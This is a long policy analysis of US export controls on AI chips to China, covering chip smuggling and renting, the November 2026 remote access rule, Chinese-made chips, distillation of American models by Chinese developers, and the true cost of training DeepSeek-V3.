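Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reports, which account for the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents mentioned above, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025, so the lower end assumes that almost all smuggling was detected. In September 2026 it checked the result against trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports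 to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but as with SemiAnalysis's version, mismatches in trade data are common and some have innocent causes.

These estimates cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the trade grew quickly from 140,000 chips in 2024, the total could have reached 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and more than a million by late 2026. A reasonable range for the total by now is half a million to 1.5 million, though the top half of that range relies heavily on SemiAnalysis's private data.

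Official findings are much narrower. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The statement mainly concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly agreed $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

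On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Anyone who wants to sell them goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will deny by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The listing therefore provides no new evidence for estimating how many chips reached China.

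Smuggling on this scale shows that the controls can be evaded but still limit supply to some degree, since buyers who obtain chips illegally must want more than they can get lawfully. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's compute from about 1.2 million to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips. If training runs grew in the same proportion, the lag formula implies that smuggling shortened the lag by only about two months, or nearly four at the top of Epoch AI's range.

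### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Renting computing power over the internet remained lawful until November 2026 because BIS did not treat supplying it as an export. BIS decided this in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

Renting from cloud companies is the least certain of the four sources, because the companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. A blog post of May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It cites Epoch AI data showing that the main American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, and estimates how much of this could be going to Chinese customers after American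 developers have rented theirs. The true amount is probably far below the upper bound. But even the lower bound is as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, so renting may have weakened the controls more than smuggling did for most of the period since 2022.

The remote access rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre's suppliers need a licence if the centre provides compute with a combined TPP above 12,000,000 to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

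An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. It applies to the combined computing power of a single data centre or a group of data centres networked to share work and data as one system. The requirement also covers changes of use. For example, a data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence when it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

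Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same speed per chip, a Chinese company could stay under the threshold with 760 chips and repeat that run in about 153 days.

Training a frontier model this way is not feasible. If the 760 chips achieved 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would complete just under 10²⁵ FLOP a year. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which would take these chips more than fifty years. The threshold has less effect on experiments and on serving users, which take most of a developer's compute and do not need thousands of chips in one place.

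The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any purpose, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. An American cloud company can still build a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but its suppliers need a separate licence if it plans to rent a large amount of compute to Chinese customers.

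Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date may "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social media app shows its users. ByteDance and Alibaba have obvious uses for such systems. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption works only if data centres know what their customers are running.

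It is too early to measure the rule's effect. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still approve a lot of renting. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether past arrangements were legal can be contested. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. But they also cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the rule on 17 November, two days before it took effect.

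### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip of 2025, performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four-fifths the rate of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000, which also included the weaker 910B. This comes to between about 160,000 and 320,000 H100-equivalents for the year, depending on which figure is right and how many of the chips were 910Cs. The higher figure is about a sixth of what Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026.

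Manufacturing is one reason for the low output. Huawei designs its own chips but depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, to make them. Export controls on equipment keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC has to make fine patterns with older machines in more steps, which is slower and produces more defective chips. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom industry expert, also named these machines as a remaining bottleneck.

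Tao reports that SMIC's monthly capacity grew from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers in the year to September 2026. Wafers are the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. These figures cover every kind of chip SMIC makes, including many for cars and household appliances, so they are a poor measure of its capacity to make AI chips.

The other reason is high-bandwidth memory, a type of fast memory. BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and the leading makers are South Korean and American, so a Chinese company that solved its processor problems could still lack the memory to go with them. In late November, Washington was considering further limits on both memory and chipmaking equipment, according to a Bloomberg report carried with the Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

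Chinese chips are also harder to use in large numbers. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that their supply was split among many developers and that defects were common, making large training runs "much more difficult, though not impossible". Most Chinese developers have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. About a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives, but these do not work with one another.

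At least one large model has nevertheless been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had used 8,192 of its Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Chinese chips can therefore support a substantial training run, though this one used about one-fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. Huawei also had a strong incentive to make the run succeed, since it was demonstrating its own product.

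Claims about other models need more care, because running a model on a chip is much easier than training it on one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro runs on several Ascend systems, but this does not show that DeepSeek trained it on them. The Chinese analysts Tao quotes make the same distinction. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. Xiang expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time, partly because large training clusters cost so much.

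Chinese chips can therefore relieve a shortage without matching Nvidia's at training. Each Ascend that answers users' questions frees an Nvidia chip for research.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls will eventually backfire, extending an argument that critics made in 2022. If barring Nvidia gives Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked, their chips will improve sooner, and the United States will lose both the sales and the leverage it had while China depended on American chips.

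The shift in customers is plausible. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. Ma Jihua, another analyst Tao quotes, said companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to change their plans, and that a long interruption could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

In 2026, Washington offered Chinese companies a good Nvidia chip and Beijing restricted its import. This supports the usual reply, that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, better than Beijing's 2014 plan does. If the Chinese government is willing to reserve the market for Huawei, lifting the controls will not bring back the old dependence. Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing became so determined only after 2022, when it learned that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. That may be true, but it is a stronger argument against having imposed the controls than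 for lifting them now, since Beijing would expect them to return.

It is less clear that Chinese chips would improve sooner. More customers help a chipmaker only if it can make more chips, and Huawei's main difficulty seems to be production. Chinese buyers are paying smugglers for Nvidia chips and renting others abroad, so demand for computing power already exceeds what Chinese factories supply. Extra demand does not give SMIC better lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory. It does bring in money for Chinese companies to develop their own, but that takes years. In the short run, controls on equipment and memory hold back China's chip industry, even though controls on chips encourage it.

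Huang's argument is therefore more convincing about the 2030s than about 2027, and stronger against restricting chips alone than against restricting both chips and chipmaking equipment. If China learned to make advanced lithography machines and memory in large quantities, demand protected from foreign competition would start to matter a great deal, and the controls would have helped to provide it.

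### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group has tried to quantify the effects of both policies by comparing the AI computing power installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies from any source. In its strict scenario, Washington firmly enforces rules against smuggling and remote access and ends H200 licences. In its transactional scenario, Washington treats compute as something to bargain with and lets Chinese companies rent it from the large American cloud companies, where the government can monitor its use.

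| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict | 12× | 17× | 5× |

The gap in 2027 would be twelvefold under the strict policy, double the sixfold gap expected without it. This implies the strong claim that, without the policy, smuggling, renting and licensed sales would together supply about half the compute Chinese companies could use that year.

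By 2030, Chinese chip output matters as much as American policy. Strict enforcement could leave a gap in computing power of 5 to 17 times. The strict policy makes the gap 3.4 times as large as the transactional one does if Chinese output grows slowly, but only 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. Assuming that training runs followed the national figures, the lag formula implies that these differences would add about five months to the Chinese lag in the slow-growth case and two months in the fast-growth case.

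The table also shows that if Huang is entirely right, and Chinese output grows quickly under strict controls and slowly without them, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would then gain the United States only a larger lead in the years before 2030. If the controls have no effect on Chinese output, strict ones leave a larger gap in 2030 whether that output grows quickly or slowly.

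Rhodium Group thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Both scenarios also assume that BIS can close the routes it has so far failed to close.

The lag formula requires the compute gap between two training runs, which none of these numbers measures. The national figures cover every company's chips and every use of them, including the large American capacity that serves customers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which is much smaller than Rhodium Group's sixfold national gap. The gap between training runs could be smaller still if a Chinese developer put more of its chips into one model, or larger if its chips were of several makes and spread over many sites.

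A national shortage of computing power does not necessarily prevent a single large training run. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. That many H100s are equivalent to only about 5% of the compute China had at the end of 2025. The difficulty for a Chinese developer is getting that many good chips into one system and having enough left over for the experiments it needs to decide what to train.

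## What followers gain from published methods and from distillation

The case for the controls also depends on followers being unable to make up for missing chips with knowledge gained from others. A follower can use a published method, learn that something is possible, or train on a stronger model's answers. Each saves some compute, but if the leader saves the same proportion, a tenfold compute advantage stays tenfold.

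### Published methods

A research paper can spare a follower months of failed experiments, but the leader can read it too. DeepSeek explained how it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and American developers could use those methods as freely as Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers even build products on Chinese open models. Researchers also carry knowledge both ways when they change jobs, and American companies probably gain more from this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

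Epoch AI cites one economic estimate of how much companies gain from each other's research. When firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research, a company's own market value rose by 2–3%. Market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but an effect this small gives little reason to think that other people's research could replace nine-tenths of a developer's chips.

### Knowing that something is possible

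Leading developers often announce a result without disclosing the method. Rivals still learn from the announcement that the problem can be solved and roughly where to look for a solution.

In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence far better than any other program, but described the design only in outline. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months, without knowing the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained the original. On the proteins from the competition where DeepMind had demonstrated AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. Nobody knows how long the team would have needed to match AlphaFold 2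 without the full method, because DeepMind published it on the day RoseTTAFold came out.

A university could do this because AlphaFold 2 was small. Training it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what xAI later used to train Grok 4. The case shows that a capable team can work out a secret method quickly, but chips were hardly an obstacle here.

Reasoning models are a closer comparison. OpenAI announced o1, the first of them, in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek put a preview of a reasoning model online in November and released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. For a tenfold gap, the lag formula predicts a delay of about 11 months, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1.

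Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and R1 came close to it only on some benchmarks. Reasoning was a new technique that produced large gains from little extra compute, so a shortage of chips mattered less than usual. DeepSeek may also have learned directly from OpenAI's models. In testimony to the House committee on China, Mahmood (2026) quoted the committee's 2025 finding that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. If that is right, the four months are not a reliable measure of how quickly a follower can catch up when it knows only that something is possible.

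Epoch AI has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after o1. If the rumour is true, even a company with plenty of chips needed far longer to turn the technique into a product than to reproduce it.

### Why copying still takes chips

A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a new model with it. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. The follower also has to find out which settings suit its own model and data, and followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still experiment a lot. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold gap.

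### How distillation works

With distillation, a follower trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of a teacher model that another company paid to train. The term originally meant a stricter method, in which the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models do not reveal those probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text alone.

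In practice the work goes roughly like this:

1. The follower collects prompts in an area where its model is weak, such as programming. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get.
2. It sends the prompts to a stronger model and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
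4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers piece by piece. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model can now solve some of the problems, and it moves on to reinforcement learning.

A follower can also use the stronger model to clean up training data or to grade its own model's attempts, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Grading matters most for work that is hard to check automatically, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

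Distillation saves compute, among other things. A developer without a teacher model has to produce its own training examples, usually by having a model try each problem many times and keeping the few good attempts. Lambert, who helped build the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3, says its synthetic data took millions of chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, though on different chips. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", and points out that a Chinese company can get access to a banned model far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

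Distillation also saves human labour. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have doctors, programmers and mathematicians solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese developers distill mainly because it is much cheaper than managing human experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, also describes distillation as a quick fix for missing data. If so, distillation makes up more for a shortage of data, which Chinese companies could also fix with money, than for a shortage of chips.

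### How much compute distillation saves

In the best public example of distillation, DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training set had about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The smaller models were then tested on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students; MATH, a set of somewhat easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions with four answer choices each.

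| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept between 87% and 97% of its teacher's score, depending on the test. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its score on the science questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

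Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute distillation had saved by comparing the students with ordinary models. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A likely reason is that a few billion tokens can teach a model how to lay out a mathematical solution, but not all the chemistry and biology it failed to learn in pre-training. Distillation can therefore save far more compute for a follower that wants one narrow skill than for one that wants to match a frontier model's full range of abilities.

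Evidence on broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because the developers also made other improvements. Another hint is that human judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters, judging by its speed. GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some other tests. These comparisons measure training data and model size, neither of which converts directly into compute.

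Epoch AI tentatively guesses from these few cases that distillation narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. A threefold gain would cut an 11-month lag by four or five months, more than the estimated effect of smuggling. Distillation helps only followers, because a leader has no stronger model to copy.

### What the follower still has to do itself

Training on another model's outputs takes little compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, training a model of R1's size on 400 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the total compute used to train R1. The follower needs its chips for the steps before and after this training.

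A developer needs a large model that has already learned to predict text before it can distill anything, because a small student model loses too much of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of abilities. Reinforcement learning follows distillation. Lambert says most of the compute in this stage goes into generating attempts, which must come from the model being trained. The model learns from the results of its own attempts, including its mistakes, and a stronger model's solutions would seldom contain those particular mistakes.

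Borrowed reasoning helps reinforcement learning get started, because a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward and so learns nothing from trying. But Millidge points out that DeepSeek managed without it. The R1 paper describes a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. This was less efficient and the results were a bit odd, but it worked. Millidge thinks the much more serious obstacles are getting a good supply of practice problems and reliable ways of checking the answers, which a developer has to build itself.

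Developers have been shifting compute towards reinforcement learning, so distillation can replace a shrinking share of training compute. Lambert thinks distillation contributed more when fine-tuning was the main step after pre-training, and expects its effect to keep falling.

Commentators also disagree about whether a distilled model can overtake the model it learned from. Interconnected assumes that it can't, and even suggests that letting rivals distill might keep them behind. Lambert disagrees. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will overtake the American frontier this way.

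### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 23 February Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies had gone through resellers. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

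Anthropic later also accused Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, puts Alibaba's share at more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and the total for all four companies at more than 44.8 million. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Z.ai and StepFun to the list of accused companies, MeriTalk reported.

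DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open models. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, so some such activity very likely took place. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said the American companies regard it as a breach of their terms of service. Distillation itself is ordinary practice, and Anthropic uses it on its own models.

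Anthropic also argued that rapid Chinese progress is not evidence that innovation has beaten the chip controls, because the progress depends in significant part on American models. This is a fair objection to crediting scarcity for Chinese efficiency, since gains taken from American models are not Chinese inventions. It does less to defend the controls, because a Chinese developer that matches a frontier model partly by training on Claude's outputs has still matched it.

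Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it too. The calculation above only partly supports this. The supply of chips limits how good a model the follower can build with the borrowed answers, but hardly limits how many answers it can use.

### How much recent Chinese models owe to distillation

According to CyberScoop, the three American agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. CNAS similarly argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort if they gained nothing from it. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

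Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February figures. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, was too small to matter. He may be slightly too dismissive, since on his assumptions DeepSeek got between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, and the Qwen models it trained by distillation improved a great deal on about 4 billion. However, those models started out much weaker, and some of DeepSeek's requests to Claude were for harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions, which would not make a model more capable.

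The volume of borrowed data is a crude measure of its benefit. Lambert notes that outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model than the current leader. To measure the benefit properly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the borrowed data and once without. CNAS points out that nobody outside the companies has what this experiment requires, and that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

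Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and trail further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, because answers in programming and science are easier to copy. But a decision to devote scarce compute to the skills that customers pay for would produce it too, so comparing finished models does not settle whether distillation is responsible either.

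SCSP accepts that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese benchmark scores does not show what caused it. Its chart shows the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns they describe, and the gap widened while those campaigns were going on. Unreported distillation before late 2024 could also have contributed to the narrowing.

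Timing also suggests that two recent models did not depend heavily on distillation from the newest American model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out so soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably played no part in training them. Kimi K3 still scored 158 on the index, against 163 for Fable 5. If he is right, Kimi K3 did not get that close by copying Fable 5, though it could have learned from older American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also found analysts who considered distillation only part of the explanation.

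According to Interconnected, distillation appeals most to independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because large technology groups can train on data from their other businesses. ByteDance fits this explanation better than the accusation against Alibaba does. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. If the report is accurate, Zhang thought that distillation would help but that ByteDance could manage without it.

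People who train models professionally mostly describe distillation as a useful head start, but I would have to change my view of how much Chinese developers depend on it if someone published the missing experiment.

Lambert and Millidge both work on open models and use distillation, so they know the practice well but also have an interest in playing down alarm about it.

### The restrictions of late 2026

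American developers began to close off access in the autumn. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning in October. It said the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was now "10 to 100 times lower", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Even a cut of that size might leave a useful amount. On Lambert's assumptions, the 44.8 million exchanges in SCSP's count contain between 450 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. A hundredth of that is 4 to 11 billion, at least as much as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects. A month later, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) still described Chinese use of distillation as broadening and as a threat to the chip controls.

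Anthropic and OpenAI addressed resellers in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, from 12 November, and that OpenAI has required approval for services that resell direct access to its models since 20 November. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

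By late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) had reported delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and DeepSeek's next flagship model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also describes pressure from both chip curbs and the distillation crackdown. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November, a day before OpenAI's new requirement, so nobody can yet tell how much of any delay comes from having fewer chips and how much from having less access to model outputs for distillation.

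Forecasts of the long-term effect differ. Interconnected expects a temporary setback that hurts independent developers most, because China could build up its own expert-data industry if there were demand. Millidge agrees that China has plenty of experts. CNAS sees that industry's underdevelopment as a sign that Chinese companies may depend on distillation today. Both can be right, since a company may depend on distillation now and replace it within a year or two. Chinese developers can also learn from each other's open models, which no American company can withdraw.

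### If the leading developers slowed down

The dispute matters most for a proposal that American companies slow their progress to leave more time for safety work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current lag is weak evidence of what would happen then. They separate China's home-grown capability, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, from the capability it derives from the US. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and Chinese engineers' use of American models in their daily work.

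If the leading US developers slowed down, Chinese developers would keep making gains from their own work. Their gains from American work would slow, because there would be fewer new methods and models to learn from. Distilling existing models could still bring them most of the way to the old frontier, but would do little to help them pass it.

The lag formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the leader stopped making progress while a follower was 11 months behind and had a tenth of the leader's compute. At its old pace, the follower would catch up in 11 months. If half of its progress in methods had come from the United States and that source was cut off, it would need about 14 months. If its compute growth also fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, because it could no longer smuggle or rent chips, it would need about 21 months. These shares are illustrative, since nobody has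 measured the real ones.

tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and they think it is relatively easy to fix. Lambert thinks the reverse. In February he wrote that it seemed almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models, and that restricting chip sales would achieve far more. Anthropic's October figures suggest that a company can at least make it much harder without withdrawing its models from sale.

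## DeepSeek-V3 and what its efficiency shows

People who argue that the controls backfire usually cite DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from December 2024, as an example of scarcity causing efficiency gains that would not otherwise have come. DeepSeek, which is funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. The software developer Simon Willison concluded that a model of the 2024 frontier could now be trained for less than $6 million. If a shortage of chips leads to models this cheap, the controls look self-defeating.

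### Checking the figures

DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to check its arithmetic on V3's training cost. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. According to Epoch AI, each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours. That makes 2.66 million chip-hours for all the text. Later stages, such as training the model to handle long documents, bring the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

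The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives the compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI does the same calculation and rounds the result to 3 × 10²⁴. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, counts 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, probably because it includes the work of relating each token to the ones before it. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also reports that the chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate the run would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the original figure.

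All these numbers come from DeepSeek. Anyone who downloads the model can confirm its size, but outsiders cannot confirm how much text it was trained on, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and thought the reported costs were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

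V3 is most often compared with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that the American company Meta released in July 2024. V3 matched or beat it on many benchmarks. Epoch AI puts Llama's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11.5 times V3's. Llama also took about 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.8 million. These ratios are close, so each chip must have done about the same amount of useful arithmetic per hour for both companies, some 340 trillion operations a second. V3 was therefore cheaper to train because it needed less arithmetic, not because DeepSeek got more work out of each chip than Meta did.

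### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost covers one training run, priced at chip rental rates. It leaves out experiments, salaries and overheads. DeepSeek did a lot of testing before that run. For example, its engineers tried 8-bit arithmetic on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3.

Denain and Wu found what share of research compute spending went to final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost between about $25 million and $58 million. The true figure could be outside that range, since each company's share covers all the models it released in a year.

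DeepSeek also needed the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and H20s, some of which were still on order. Amodei estimates that this many chips would cost around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $40 million. He says the chip count may be wrong. The H100s are the most doubtful part, because the controls had always barred them and Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules.

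Rental prices allow a fair comparison between training runs, but they are a poor guide to what another company would need to spend to produce a model like V3 from scratch.

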